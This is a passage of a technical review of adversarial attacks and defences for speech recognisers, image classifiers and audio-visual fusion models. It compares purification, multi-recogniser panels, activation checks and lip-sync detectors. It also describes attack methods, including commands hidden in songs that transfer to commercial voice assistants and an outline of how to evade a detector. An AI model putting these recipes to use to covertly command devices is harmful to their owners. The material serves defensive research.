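| AudioCaps recordings | None | 94% | 86% |
| | Diffusion purification | 89% | 81% |

Dou and colleagues applied the defences to files they had already perturbed, so CrossFire succeeded without being adapted to any of the defences. Purification did much worse than would be expected from DiffPure's or AudioPure's own tests.

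The larger perturbation budgets probably account for some of it. The attack could change the photographs by up to 16/255, four times what Nie and colleagues allowed on ImageNet. It could change the recordings by up to 0.05, which is 25 times AudioPure's usual budget if both papers scale the waveform alike. AudioPure was already less effective at 0.016. A purifier set for small perturbations can't be expected to remove large ones, and Dou and colleagues don't report trying different amounts of noise. Their results show that an off-the-shelf purifier may do very little against a strong attack on a shared embedding, but they don't show how well a carefully tuned one would work.

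### What carries over from images to sound

The principle carries over well between images and audio. Discarding what people don't perceive, comparing two answers, and masking a perturbation with noise have each worked to some degree on both.

Code written for images transfers less well to audio. A spectrogram is two-dimensional, so an image model can purify it as if it were a picture. Wu and colleagues tried this by training an image diffusion model on spectrograms. It kept 71% robust accuracy under their ℓ∞ attack and 49% under the ℓ2 attack, while the waveform model kept 84% under both. They suspect that the spectrogram has already lost too much information. WaveGuard got its best results from Mel spectrograms, but there the loss of information hindered the attacker, who had to keep two transcripts in agreement. Even on waveforms, DiffPure's equations left audible noise in the output until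 Wu and colleagues changed how much randomness each reverse step adds and replaced the noise schedule with DiffWave's own. For images, the two settings of that randomness give similar results.

A defence's results on images may not hold for audio. Hussain and colleagues note that informed attackers have broken most input transformations for image classifiers, while Mel inversion and LPC withstood such attacks in their tests until the perturbation was loud. They suggest that targeted speech attacks are harder because they must get every character of a sentence right before and after the transformation, rather than a single label. If they are correct, the defender's advantage is specific to speech transcription, and a classifier that picks one of ten spoken digits would not share it. In AudioPure's tests on that task, accuracy with the simple transformations fell to 1%.

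Attacks needed much less adjustment than defences to move from images to speech. Researchers used PGD, BPDA and EOT on both. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to attack their own image purifier, and Wu and colleagues used almost the same method against the speech purifier.

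## A speech defence that stacks three techniques

The input defences above each rely mainly on one way of changing the input. Du and colleagues' adaptive unified defense framework (2024) combines three techniques. It adds reverberation to copies of a recording, puts noise into the pauses, and has several speech recognisers transcribe the results. If the transcripts differ too much, the framework raises an alarm but doesn't try to repair the recording. WaveGuard makes a similar comparison with one transformation and one recogniser.

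Du and colleagues chose the three parts to exploit what they see as weaknesses of existing attacks. A perturbation is fitted to one exact waveform, so reverberation should spoil it. It usually runs continuously through the whole recording, so interruptions should also spoil it. It is fitted to one recogniser, so other recognisers should still transcribe the original sentence. They also expect that planning for all three parts at once will require too much computation for an attacker.

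### One recording, step by step

Suppose an attacker has altered a recording of "Life was like a box of chocolate" so that DeepSpeech transcribes it as "This audio has been attacked". (Du and colleagues use this example.) The framework first measures how loud the recording is. It squares the sample values, averages them, takes the root, and expresses the result in decibels as a sound pressure level, SPL. The loudness then determines N, the number of room impulse responses to use:

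$$N=\log_2\left(\frac{50+\text{SPL}}{2}\right), \qquad N\ge 3$$

The framework picks N impulse responses at random from existing collections and convolves the recording with each one. This gives N copies, each sounding as if someone had played the recording in a different room.

Next, a voice activity detector marks the stretches of each copy that contain no speech, and the framework adds a little Gaussian noise to each stretch. Du and colleagues compared several detectors and kept the most accurate, which still misclassified 10.7% of frames in ordinary recordings and 12.6% in attacked ones.

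DeepSpeech 0.1.0, the recogniser that the framework protects, transcribes the original recording. DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe transcribe the altered copies. Another setting determines whether these three split the copies or each transcribe all of them.

Finally, the framework calculates the word error rate between each copy's transcript and DeepSpeech's transcript of the original, then averages the results. In the example, the copies' transcripts should be close to "Life was like a box of chocolate", which has no words in common with "This audio has been attacked", so the framework flags the recording. Du and colleagues set the threshold so that the framework flags fewer than 5% of ordinary recordings.

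### How much the framework adapts

The framework is called adaptive mainly because N depends on loudness. The values below are hand calculations from the formula, not Du and colleagues' own figures.

| Loudness | N |
|---|---|
| 0 dB | 4.6 |
| 40 dB | 5.5 |
| 60 dB | 5.8 |
| 90 dB | 6.1 |

Going from 40 to 60 dB means a tenfold increase in amplitude, but it adds only about a third of an impulse response. With 16-bit samples, no recording can exceed about 90 dB, so N never reaches seven. With samples scaled from −1 to 1, the loudness can't exceed 0 dB, and N stays between 3 and 4.6. Du and colleagues explain how the recognisers share the copies using an example with N = 12, or four copies for each recogniser. By their formula, that would require a recording of about 8,142 dB, so the example can only be meant to illustrate the sharing.

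Loudness is also a poor sign of an attack. A perturbation 31 dB quieter than the speech raises the overall level by only about 0.003 dB, so the framework treats the attacked and clean recordings the same way. In their earlier 2020 version, Du and colleagues tried to respond to the perturbation using the noise that a voice detector found. They dropped this because a recording of a single word may have no silence in which to detect noise.

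A fixed setting of six impulse responses would probably work about as well. An attacker can't predict which rooms the framework will draw because it draws them at random, not because it adapts to the input.

### Reverberation, noise and a panel of recognisers

Reverberation doesn't remove a perturbation. Convolution is linear, so for a recording x, a perturbation δ and a room r,

$$(x+\delta)*r = x*r+\delta*r$$

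The room filters the speech and the perturbation in the same way, and leaves them at roughly the same relative loudness. The attack fails because the recogniser was trained on similar variation in speech and so tolerates echoes, whereas the attacker fitted the perturbation to a recording without echoes. One weakness is that the convolution in the equation is differentiable, so an attacker can apply expectation over transformation (EOT) with many simulated rooms, much as attacks through loudspeakers already do.

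Inserting noise into pauses is a less disruptive version of an earlier defence. Yang and colleagues split a recording into pieces, transcribed them separately, and compared the result with the transcript of the whole. The two transcripts should be much the same for ordinary speech, but may differ for an attack if the perturbation depends on context that the split removes. Du and colleagues found it hard to choose the number of pieces. Splitting in two missed many attacks, and splitting in three damaged ordinary speech enough to cause more false alarms. Their framework avoids cutting through words by working only in the pauses.

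Other speech defences had added only random noise, either to the whole recording or to certain frequency bands. Kwon and colleagues, for example, reduced an attack's success rate from 100% to 6.21% by adding a little extra distortion. Du and colleagues found that these noise defences worked well against Carlini and Wagner's attack but badly against black-box attacks. They explain that black-box attackers have no gradients and so need larger perturbations, which survive small changes to the recording.

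The idea of using several recognisers comes from *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2019). In multiversion programming, several teams write the same program independently, in the hope that an exploit that breaks one version will not work on the others. The paper applies this reasoning to speech recognisers. This approach depends on the recognisers failing differently, and Xu, Yu and Chen (2019) object in *LanCe* that such a detector cannot catch an attack that transfers between them.

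### What the tests covered

For the standard attacks, Du and colleagues made 500 adversarial examples from 250 recordings in Common Voice and 250 in TIMIT, an older collection of read sentences. They used target phrases of three to five words to save computation. The framework detected every example made with Carlini and Wagner's attack. Only this framework and diffusion purification (AudioPure) gave promising results against SMACK, a black-box attack that reconstructs the speech signal and also works over the air.

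They also tested three attacks that they call adaptive. The scores use an unusual definition of accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}=1-\text{false-positive rate}-\text{false-negative rate}$$

A score of 98.2% means that the false-positive rate and the share of attacks missed add up to 1.8%. A detector that flags 30% of recordings at random scores zero, because it has a false-positive rate of 30% and misses 70% of attacks. Du and colleagues report that simple defences fell to 0% under a reverberation-aware attack, so those defences did no better than guessing.

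| Attack | What the attacker plans for | What the attacker leaves out | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | A target with no pauses to fill with noise | Reverberation and the other recognisers | 99.7% |
| Reverberation-aware | 16 room impulse responses | The other recognisers | 98.2% |
| Several recognisers | Recognisers whose weights the attacker has | Reverberation, and the internals of Google's and Amazon's systems | 98.5% |

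The single-word test is the largest, with 9,000 adversarial examples made from one-second commands such as "yes" and "stop". It shows that the framework still works when the noise step does nothing. But the attacker uses the ordinary attack and does not try to make the examples survive reverberation or fool a second recogniser. The test therefore covers the failure of one component and gives little evidence of how the framework would perform against an attacker who knows about the defence.

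In the stronger, reverberation-aware attack, the attacker minimises the average loss over 16 rooms without knowing which rooms the framework will draw. The score against this attack rose from 89.2% in the 2020 version to 98.2%, which Du and colleagues credit to the added recognisers. The gain against this attack is real, but the attacker targeted only DeepSpeech, so adding other recognisers would be expected to help.

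When attacking several recognisers, Du and colleagues could not compute gradients through Google's or Amazon's systems because they had no access to the weights. They concede that this attack is imperfect. An outside attacker would lack those weights too, but could use open models as stand-ins.

Du and colleagues tried to combine the attack on reverberation with the attack on several recognisers but gave up because it took too much computation. They argue that the computation grows exponentially as the attacker accounts for more of the defence, but this does not follow from their loss function. Averaging over 16 rooms and four recognisers takes 64 gradient computations per step, four times as many as the 16 rooms alone. Their reverberation-aware attack took about half an hour per recording, so the combined version might take a couple of hours if all the recognisers took equally long to run.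 An attacker could also sample a few combinations at each step instead of computing all 64. Finding a perturbation that satisfies every combination may still be hard, but the amount of computation is a weak obstacle for an attacker who needs only one working file.

### Would people hear the attack?

Du and colleagues also found that the perturbation grew as they included more rooms and recognisers, until it was louder than the speech. They accept that such an attack might beat the framework, but say that a person would easily notice it.

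This is a fair point about the attack they built. If the only perturbations that beat a defence drown out the original sentence, the defence has made attacking much harder. But their result doesn't show that a better optimiser would need perturbations as loud. The reply also depends on somebody listening to the audio, and nobody is when software transcribes a stored archive.

A listener may also hear something odd without recognising an attack. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, hid commands such as "open the door" in songs and played them to 38 people. Over a laptop's speakers, listeners called the attacked songs normal 13% of the time and noisy 72% of the time, and heard background speech in the other 15%. Even after a second hearing, they made out only 3.7% of the commands. With noise-cancelling headphones,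 they heard background speech 46% of the time and made out 22.6% of the commands. These perturbations were much quieter than those in Du and colleagues' combined attack, and a song hides added sound better than a sentence read aloud does.

### Attacks that transfer between recognisers

The panel of recognisers is useful only if an attack on one usually fails on the others. Du and colleagues say that nobody has yet designed a successful transferable attack on speech. Abdullah and colleagues had supported this claim in 2020, when their attacks failed to transfer between copies of DeepSpeech, but the claim was out of date by 2024.

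Three years earlier, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* had described adversarial examples that transferred from DeepSpeech 0.1.0, the version that Du and colleagues protect. The survey modified the gradient-based attack that had failed to transfer, adding random noise during the optimisation so that the examples depended less on fine detail. For five of ten phrases, some of the recordings also fooled Microsoft's speech service.

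| Target phrase | Fooled DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Of these, also fooled DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Of these, also fooled Microsoft's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| "where is my car" | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| "how is the weather" | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| "open the front door" | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| "open the website" | 69 | 0 | 30 |
| "turn off the light" | 92 | 0 | 87 |

The test was lenient because it counted an attack as successful if the phrase appeared anywhere among DeepSpeech's ten likeliest transcripts or Microsoft's five likeliest. The perturbations were also loud, only about 4 to 12 dB below the music that carried them. The survey also reports a separate test in which the code of an earlier attack, Devil's Whisper, produced examples for two phrases that fooled both Google's and Microsoft's services. Du and colleagues' panel includes Google's recogniser.

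Adversarial recordings transferred inconsistently between recognisers, which helps the defender. A recording that makes Microsoft's service output "turn off the light" would still have raised an alarm on a panel that compared the service's transcript with that of DeepSpeech 0.2.0. However, Du and colleagues average the similarity scores, so an attacker may not have to fool every recogniser. If two of three recognisers match the attacked transcript exactly and the third does not match it at all, the average similarity is about two thirds. Whether that raises an alarm depends on how much the recognisers disagree about ordinary speech in echoing rooms, because the threshold has to allow for that disagreement.

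Fang and colleagues made transfer much more reliable. They start with a synthetic voice speaking the target command and turn it down as far as they can while it still works on every model they use to build the attack. They then adjust this quiet voice against four small open recognisers in shuffled order, carrying information from each model to the next. Two of the recognisers are convolutional networks, which are good at local detail, and two are transformers, which are better at relating distant parts of a recording. The attacker never queries the target system. Building one example takes about ten minutes on a single graphics card.

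They tested ten commands on speech services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI, and on 16 open recognisers. They found at least one working example for every command on every system. Perturbations were on average 22 dB quieter than the song on the online services and 20 dB quieter on the open recognisers. On average, 81% of the commands worked when the attack was built on one model, 99% with two models and 100% with four.

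The choice of recogniser also seems to matter. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites an analysis in which recurrent networks are among the factors that limit transfer. DeepSpeech is recurrent, so results with it may make a panel of recognisers look safer than it would be with newer models. Fang and colleagues noticed that more accurate recognisers tended to be easier to fool, perhaps because they pick up fainter speech. They tested Whisper, an open recogniser from OpenAI that was not used to build the attack. The smallest version tested required a perturbation 18 dB below the song, while a quieter one, 24 dB below the song, was enough for the large version.

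None of this directly tests Du and colleagues' framework. Fang and colleagues counted a command as successful if any one of several files fooled a given system, and a different file could succeed on the next system. To avoid setting off the framework's alarm, a single file has to fool both DeepSpeech and most of the panel, after the framework has added reverberation and noise. Fang and colleagues did play their files to Siri and Alexa through a loudspeaker. All ten commands worked on both, and an average of 6.6 out of ten files worked for each command. But the loudspeaker was about 10 cm from the device in a quiet office, where a microphone picks up little echo.

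Their method still gives a reason to doubt the reverberation step. Du and colleagues rely on speech surviving an echo better than a perturbation does. A perturbation that begins as a quiet recording of the spoken command is partly speech, so it may survive too. Testing this would require running these files through the framework.

### What it costs to run

The framework adds computation, although Du and colleagues claim that it fits into various speech recognition systems without computational overhead. With N rounded to six, it needs at least six transcriptions on top of the original one, or 18 if all three extra recognisers transcribe every copy. Du and colleagues also note elsewhere that more impulse responses mean more computation. They may mean that nobody has to retrain the protected recogniser, which is true and useful. But two of the extra recognisers are commercial cloud services,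 so whoever runs the defence must also send the recordings to other companies and wait for the results.

### One check for image and audio networks

A defence can instead look inside the model it protects, which avoids running several others. Xu, Yu and Chen (2019), in *DoPa*, applied one such check to both image and audio networks. They argue that a convolutional network can react more strongly to a meaningless pattern than to a real object. When they generated patterns to excite chosen neurons as much as possible, those constrained to look natural produced an average activation of 3.5, while unconstrained ones produced 110. After the network chooses a class, DoPa therefore runs a self-verification step that compares what caused the decision with what normally causes the network to choose that class.

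For an image, it finds the region that contributed most to the decision, cuts it out, and converts it into a black-and-white map of its frequencies. It compares this map A with a stored map B for the predicted class:

$$D = 1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here |A∩B| is the number of points that are white in both maps, and |A∪B| is the number that are white in at least one. If 100 points are white in at least one map and 60 of them are white in both, D is 0.4 and the image passes. If only 50 are white in both, D is 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.46, so DoPa flags the image.

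For sound, Xu, Yu and Chen compare activations directly because they judged that converting the waveform into frequency features loses too much meaning. DoPa's score is 1 minus the correlation between the activations in the last convolutional layer and the average activations for the predicted word. Ordinary recordings usually scored below 0.1 and adversarial ones above 0.18. The threshold was 0.11.

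DoPa detected 91%, 90% and 89% of attacks on three image classifiers. On one-second spoken commands, it detected 92% to 95% of attacks made with four methods. The paper's headline rates are 90% for images and 92% for audio, although the mean for audio is nearly 94%. In the same audio test, a detector based on splitting averaged about 89%, and one based on several recognisers averaged about 75%.

These results are less informative than they look, because Xu, Yu and Chen report no false-positive rate. A detector that flagged every input would score 100% on their measure. They also didn't test an attacker who tries to keep the activations looking normal, which seems feasible, since both activations and correlation are differentiable. The audio tests used perturbations spread through the recording, but the image tests used adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns that can be stuck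 onto an object. DoPa's image defence is therefore untested against the small, invisible changes that most image defences try to stop.

In *LanCe*, the same researchers added a repair step, again using different methods for images and audio. It fills in a detected image patch from the surrounding pixels, and in audio it suppresses the activations most typical of the wrong word. Average accuracy on attacked commands rose from 8% to about 86%. Processing a command took 521 milliseconds, compared with 1,813 for the splitting defence.

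DoPa and LanCe save this time by reusing calculations that the network has already made. This requires the defender to have access to those calculations, as *A Modularized Approach* notes about self-verification. A company that buys speech recognition as an online service can't add such a check, but it could compare the service's transcripts with those of other recognisers.

### What an image version would need

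Reverberation has a reasonable counterpart in images. A random blur is also a convolution, in two dimensions instead of one. A random change of angle or lighting imitates what happens between an object and a camera, as an impulse response imitates what happens between a loudspeaker and a microphone. Image classifiers, like speech recognisers, often train on such variations and so tolerate them, but an attack may survive them too. Random rotation hardly affected Dou and colleagues' attack on image embeddings, though they had not designed the attack to withstand it.

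The noise step has no obvious counterpart for images. In speech, noise added during pauses does little harm to the surrounding words, because a recogniser can largely transcribe words one by one. A photograph has no such gaps, and a classifier gives one label to the whole picture. Adding noise only to the background would leave any perturbation on the main object intact.

Using several models can be applied directly to images. Du and colleagues took the idea partly from a 2019 image-recognition contest in which the organisers ran several classifiers on each attacked image. Comparing outputs is harder with images, though, because two labels can't partly match the way two transcripts can. A detector would have to compare the classifiers' probabilities instead.

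Transfer is also a more serious problem for images. Xu, Yu and Chen made their patches using one classifier, Inception-V3, and then used them against two others, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. According to *LanCe*, all three classifiers got only about 10% of the patched images right. A panel of the three would have been wrong about most of the images, and its members would have agreed on the wrong label if the patch had pushed them all towards it.

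## Using sight and sound to check each other

Recognisers or classifiers in a panel all read the same file, so one perturbation can mislead several of them at once. A video contains both sound and pictures, and a perturbation to one may leave the other unchanged. If someone tampers with the soundtrack of a clip of a cellist, the picture still shows a cello. A model that receives both could use the picture to override the altered sound, or it could treat the disagreement as a sign of tampering.

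Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, tested whether the second input protects a model. Their model names an event from six seconds of sound and the video frame at the midpoint of that clip. One network turns the waveform into a list of 512 numbers, called features, and another does the same for the frame. A final layer computes a score for each class from the two lists joined end to end.

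They trained the model on two collections. MIT-MUSIC has 520 videos of people playing solos on eleven instruments. Kinetics-Sounds has about 15,500 YouTube clips of 27 activities, such as chopping wood and tap dancing. Using both inputs improved accuracy on clean MIT-MUSIC clips. The model was right 88.46% of the time, compared with 81.73% for a model given only the frame and 59.62% for one given only the sound.

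### Attacking one input or both

Tian and Xu attacked the audio, the frame, or both, with full knowledge of the model. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used MIM, an iterative attack that carries part of each step's direction over to the next. The figures are the fused model's accuracy.

| Collection | Attack | Audio attacked | Frame attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC (88.46% clean) | FGSM | 50.00% | 25.00% | 15.38% |
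| | PGD | 13.46% | 1.92% | 0.00% |
| | MIM | 6.73% | 1.92% | 0.00% |
| Kinetics-Sounds (72.42% clean) | FGSM | 33.38% | 15.08% | 8.18% |
| | PGD | 6.22% | 1.90% | 0.77% |
| | MIM | 3.87% | 1.55% | 0.32% |

The model scored only 13.46% when PGD changed the sound and left the picture intact. A model using only the picture would have scored 81.73% on the same clips. Adding sound therefore let the attacker cause errors that the picture didn't prevent.

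Fusion isn't always the worse choice, though. Attacks on the sound can't affect a model that uses only the picture, but the attacker can attack the picture instead. Under FGSM, the picture-only model's accuracy fell to 11.54% on MIT-MUSIC, slightly below the fused model's 15.38% with both inputs attacked. That test set has only 104 clips, so the difference is four clips. On Kinetics-Sounds, the picture-only model did better, with 18.72% against about 8% for the fused model.

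### Why a clean picture can lose the vote

The final layer adds up the evidence from the picture and the sound. Suppose the model has to choose between a cello and a guitar, and the picture contributes 3 points in favour of the cello and the sound contributes 1. The total is 4, so the model answers "cello". If an attacker pushes the sound's contribution to −5, the total is −2 and the answer is "guitar", even though the picture still contributes 3. The sum does not limit how much one input can contribute, and ordinary training does not teach the model to discount an input whose contribution is suddenly very large.

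Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, put this into a formula for models that fuse in this way. If the attacker changes only the audio, the smallest change (in ℓ2 length) that brings the model to the point of switching to the closest wrong class is at least

$$\frac{c_a\zeta_a+c_v\zeta_v+\beta}{c_a\,\tau_a}$$

ζ is the margin by which an input's features favour the right class, c is the final layer's weight on that margin, and β is a constant. The subscripts stand for audio and video. τₐ is the fastest rate at which a change to the recording can move the audio margin. In the cello example, the numerator is 4. If cₐ is 1 and τₐ is 8, every change smaller than 0.5 is harmless. A more convincing picture, worth 6 points instead of 3, would raise that limit to 0.875. The clean picture makes the attack harder but never rules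 it out.

The formula also explains why a model that relies mostly on one input is easy to attack through it, since a large cₐ multiplies every change to the audio margin. Yang, Wei and colleagues trained a model on Kinetics-Sounds that relied mostly on the sound. Its accuracy was 64.3% on clean clips, 61.6% with the picture attacked and 11.0% with the sound attacked. Accuracy was 23.0% when they removed the sound, so attacking the sound lowered accuracy more than removing it. They used the same ℓ2 budget for both inputs, but this doesn't make the two attacks equally strong, which may account for some of the difference between the picture and sound results.

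Tian and Xu compared five ways of combining image and audio features on MIT-MUSIC. Under a joint FGSM attack, accuracy was 15.38% when the two lists of features were joined end to end and 3.85% when they were added together number by number. The other three methods let one input rescale the other. Of these, the one that kept the two lists separate afterwards scored 13.46%, and the two that summed them scored 4.81% and 3.85%. Tian and Xu infer that more interaction between the inputs may weaken the model. The differences amount to only about a dozen clips, and the attack was a one-step attack. However, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, also found joined features relatively robust until they built the attack on several models at once.

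### Separating the features and rebuilding them

Tian and Xu's own defence has two parts. The first changes how the model learns. A natural idea is to train the model to give the picture and sound of one event similar features. They did the opposite and added the cosine similarity of the two feature lists to the training loss:

$$L = L_{CE} + \frac{f_a\cdot f_v}{\|f_a\|_2\,\|f_v\|_2}$$

L_CE is the usual classification loss, which trains the model to tell the events apart. The second term is 1 when the two lists point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so training makes the lists less similar. Tian and Xu argue that the two terms together make each class form a tight cluster within the audio features and another within the visual features. An attacker must then move a clip's features further to reach the wrong class.

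The second part repairs features when the model is in use. It keeps a memory M of features from clean training clips, one memory for sound and one for pictures. Given a possibly attacked feature list f, it looks for a mixture of a few stored lists that comes close to f:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\|f-M\alpha\|_2^2+\lambda\|\alpha\|_1$$

The numbers in α set how much of each stored clip to use, and the second term keeps most of them at zero. This is called sparse coding. The rebuilt list Mα is built only from clean clips, so it leaves out any part of the perturbation that a few of them can't reproduce. A perturbation that moves a cello's features straight towards those of a real guitar could survive, because the memory contains guitars. Tian and Xu average the rebuilt list with the original because the reconstruction introduces its own errors.

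They tested the defence on MIT-MUSIC with FGSM and a budget of 0.06 for each input. If the waveform runs from −1 to 1, a change of 0.06 is only about 24 decibels below the loudest possible peak, so the audio attack was probably audible. PCL in the table is an existing defence for image classifiers, also designed to make each class form a tight cluster.

| Model | Clean | Audio attacked | Frame attacked | Both attacked | Relative improvement |
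|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.46% | 51.92% | 45.19% | 15.38% | 0 |
| Picture only | 81.73% | 81.73% | 11.54% | 11.54% | −9.29 |
| PCL | 83.65% | 81.73% | 37.50% | 36.54% | 9.60 |
| Features pulled together | 89.42% | 52.88% | 45.19% | 31.73% | 6.73 |
| Features pushed apart | 91.35% | 70.19% | 46.15% | 36.54% | 16.35 |
| Memory | 89.42% | 53.85% | 50.00% | 20.19% | 4.80 |
| Pushed apart, with memory | 90.38% | 73.08% | 53.85% | 42.31% | 20.83 |

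(The undefended figure for an attack on the frame is 45.19% here and 25.00% in Tian and Xu's first set of tests. The figures for the joint attack agree.)

Under the joint attack, the full defence raised the number of correct clips from 16 to 44 out of 104, without lowering accuracy on clean clips. All these tests use FGSM, the crude one-step search. In an appendix, Tian and Xu repeat the comparison with ten steps of MIM. When both inputs are attacked, accuracy with the full defence is 18.27% on MIT-MUSIC and 9.99% on Kinetics-Sounds, compared with close to zero on both without a defence. The defence still helps, but its accuracy on MIT-MUSIC is less than half of what it was under FGSM.

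Two other groups have since tested the defence. Yang, Wei and colleagues attacked both inputs with an ℓ2 version of PGD. The defence raised accuracy from 26.8% to 37.6% on Kinetics-Sounds and from 5.6% to 11.5% on VGGSound, another audio-visual dataset. On UCF101, where the two inputs are video frames and motion, it lowered accuracy from 43.1% to 24.3%. Zhang and colleagues found that defences without adversarial training, including this one, did about 11 points worse than those with it. They also found that attacks transfer to other models more easily when the audio and visual features are less alike, and they based their modality misalignment attack on this. This finding seems to count against a defence that deliberately makes the features dissimilar, though Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on undefended models.

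The defence makes both the picture and the sound harder to attack, but it doesn't compare them when a clip arrives to detect tampering with either one. The memory repairs each input separately, and the separation term acts only during training.

### A shortcut, and a metric that penalises it

A fused model can appear robust by ignoring one of its inputs. In the table above, PCL scores almost the same with or without an attack on the audio. The pattern is even clearer on Kinetics-Sounds, where PCL scored 64.5% on clean clips and 63.4% with the audio attacked. Its clean score was also below the picture-only model's 66.1%. PCL had evidently learned to make little use of sound. Such a model scores well on average across the three attacks because one of them hardly affects it.

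Tian and Xu therefore proposed a metric called relative improvement, which counts clean accuracy too:

$$RI=(C_m+A_m)-(C_0+A_0)$$

C is clean accuracy, A is the average accuracy over the three attacks, m is the defended model and 0 is the undefended one. For the full defence in the table, the metric is (90.38 + 56.41) − (88.46 + 37.50) = 20.83. A model that stops using one input usually loses clean accuracy, which lowers its score.

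The penalty is often too small. On Kinetics-Sounds under MIM, the picture-only model loses 6.3 points of clean accuracy but gains 18.8 points on average under attack, so its relative improvement is 12.5 even though it has no audio input. In the same test, PCL scores 19.4 and Tian and Xu's full defence only 15.5. Tian and Xu conclude that evaluations should penalise biased models more heavily. Until there is a better formula, the four separate accuracies are more informative than the single number, especially when compared with those of a picture-only model.

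### Finding the odd input out

In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) compare a model's inputs with each other. They assume that the model has three inputs and that the attacker changes one of them. On EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of videos filmed by people while cooking, a model that combined frames, motion and sound in the ordinary way named the right action in 30.2% of clean clips. When any one of the three inputs was attacked, it scored 0.0%.

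Their defence adds a small network that looks at the features of all three inputs and outputs four probabilities, one for each input being the odd one out and one for nothing being wrong. It also replaces the fusion step with four versions. Three of them leave out one input each, and the fourth uses everything. The final features are a weighted sum,

$$z_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{4} o_i\,e_i(z)$$

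where oᵢ is the probability from the small network and eᵢ is the matching version of the fusion. If the network is 90% sure that the sound is the odd one out and gives 10% to nothing being wrong, then nine tenths of the result comes from the frames and motion alone.

Yang, Lin and colleagues trained the small network and the fusion step on adversarial examples generated during training, and left the feature-extraction networks unchanged. They then tested the defence with a ten-step PGD attack on the complete defended model, so the attacker knew about the check and tried to get past it.

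| Action recognition on EPIC-Kitchens | Clean | Frames attacked | Motion attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fusion | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Odd-one-out fusion | 31.4% | 16.8% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Model trained without the attacked input | – | 21.9% | 23.8% | 25.6% |

The last row shows the accuracy a defender could reach by knowing in advance which input to ignore, and the defence comes fairly close. An earlier method, which learns how much weight to give each input and was also trained on attacked examples, kept between 6% and 14% accuracy. When Yang, Lin and colleagues replaced the small network with random guesses, accuracy under attack fell back to 0.0%.

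It identified the attacked input 73% to 89% of the time. On clean clips it was right only 67% of the time, and wrongly flagged an input in the rest. On KITTI, a driving collection with a camera image and two depth maps, it was right at least 93% of the time in every condition. Yang, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap, because the three driving inputs show much the same scene, whereas the sound of a kitchen often doesn't reveal what is in the camera image. This limits such checks, because inputs that overlap enough to be compared easily add little information to each other.

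The assumption that an attacker alters only one input is also less realistic than it looks. Software computes motion from successive video frames, so anyone who alters the video file may change the motion input too. In the driving tests, one of the depth maps comes from the stereo camera images, so an attacker with access to the camera could affect two of the three inputs.

The method needs more than one clean input. With three inputs, a model can identify a single attacked one by its disagreement with the other two. A model with only a picture and a sound can detect that they disagree, but it can't determine which one was attacked unless the perturbation leaves some other trace in the features. Yang, Lin and colleagues limit their claims to three or more inputs and leave attacks on several at once to future work.

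### Checking lips against speech

Detecting an attack is easier than deciding which input to trust, and it takes only two inputs. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (Ma, Petridis and Pantic, 2019) presents a detector for speech recognisers that use both a voice and a video of the speaker's mouth. The detector relies on SyncNet, an existing network that tests whether a soundtrack is in time with the lips.

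SyncNet measures the distance between the features of a five-frame video window and those of each stretch of sound up to a second earlier or later. In an ordinary video, one stretch matches much better than the rest. The confidence score is the median distance minus the smallest, so a clear match gives a high score. Ma and colleagues expected perturbations to weaken the match, so they flag a clip if its score is too low. They don't need to retrain the recogniser.

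They attacked the sound and the video together. In the first tests, the recogniser identified single words from BBC programmes and got 97.2% of clean clips right. As with WaveGuard, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Attack on both streams | Loudness relative to speech | Recogniser's accuracy | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, largest budget | −19 dB | 10.4% | 0.99 |
| FGSM, smallest budget | −31 dB | 38.3% | 0.83 |
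| Iterated FGSM, largest budget | −19 dB | 0.0% | 0.90 |
| Iterated FGSM, smallest budget | −31 dB | 0.1% | 0.77 |

The detector works best against the loud one-step attack, which fools the recogniser less often than the iterated attack with the same budget. The quiet iterated attack fools the recogniser almost every time and is the hardest of these to detect. Where attacks are rare, an AUC of 0.77 would be of little use on its own because most alarms would be false, which is also why a 5% false-alarm rate is high.

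Ma and colleagues also used Carlini and Wagner's method to make a second recogniser output chosen six-word commands. With the largest budget, 77% of attempts produced the exact target and the AUC was 0.90. With the smallest, the AUC was 0.83, but only 2% of attempts succeeded. Attacks that only had to get half the words right did better. In one setting, 99% of them succeeded at an AUC of 0.79.

### When both inputs support the same falsehood

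Ma and colleagues altered both streams and the detector still worked fairly well, so a detector of this kind doesn't need either input to be clean. It works only if the two perturbations disrupt the agreement between the streams. They did so here because the attack targeted only the recogniser, not SyncNet.

An attacker who knows about the check can include it. SyncNet is itself a neural network, so the attacker can compute how its confidence S changes with every pixel and sound sample, and search for changes that satisfy both aims:

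$$\min_{\delta_a,\delta_v}\;\ell\big(f(x_a+\delta_a,\,x_v+\delta_v),\,t\big)-\mu\,S(x_a+\delta_a,\,x_v+\delta_v)$$

The first term pushes the recogniser f towards the target phrase t, the second keeps the streams appearing to agree, and μ sets the balance between the two terms. Ma and colleagues report no attack of this kind. Such an attack may need larger perturbations, as attacks on WaveGuard's better transformations did, but only an experiment could show how much larger. The odd-one-out network was tested against an attacker who optimised against it but could change only one input.

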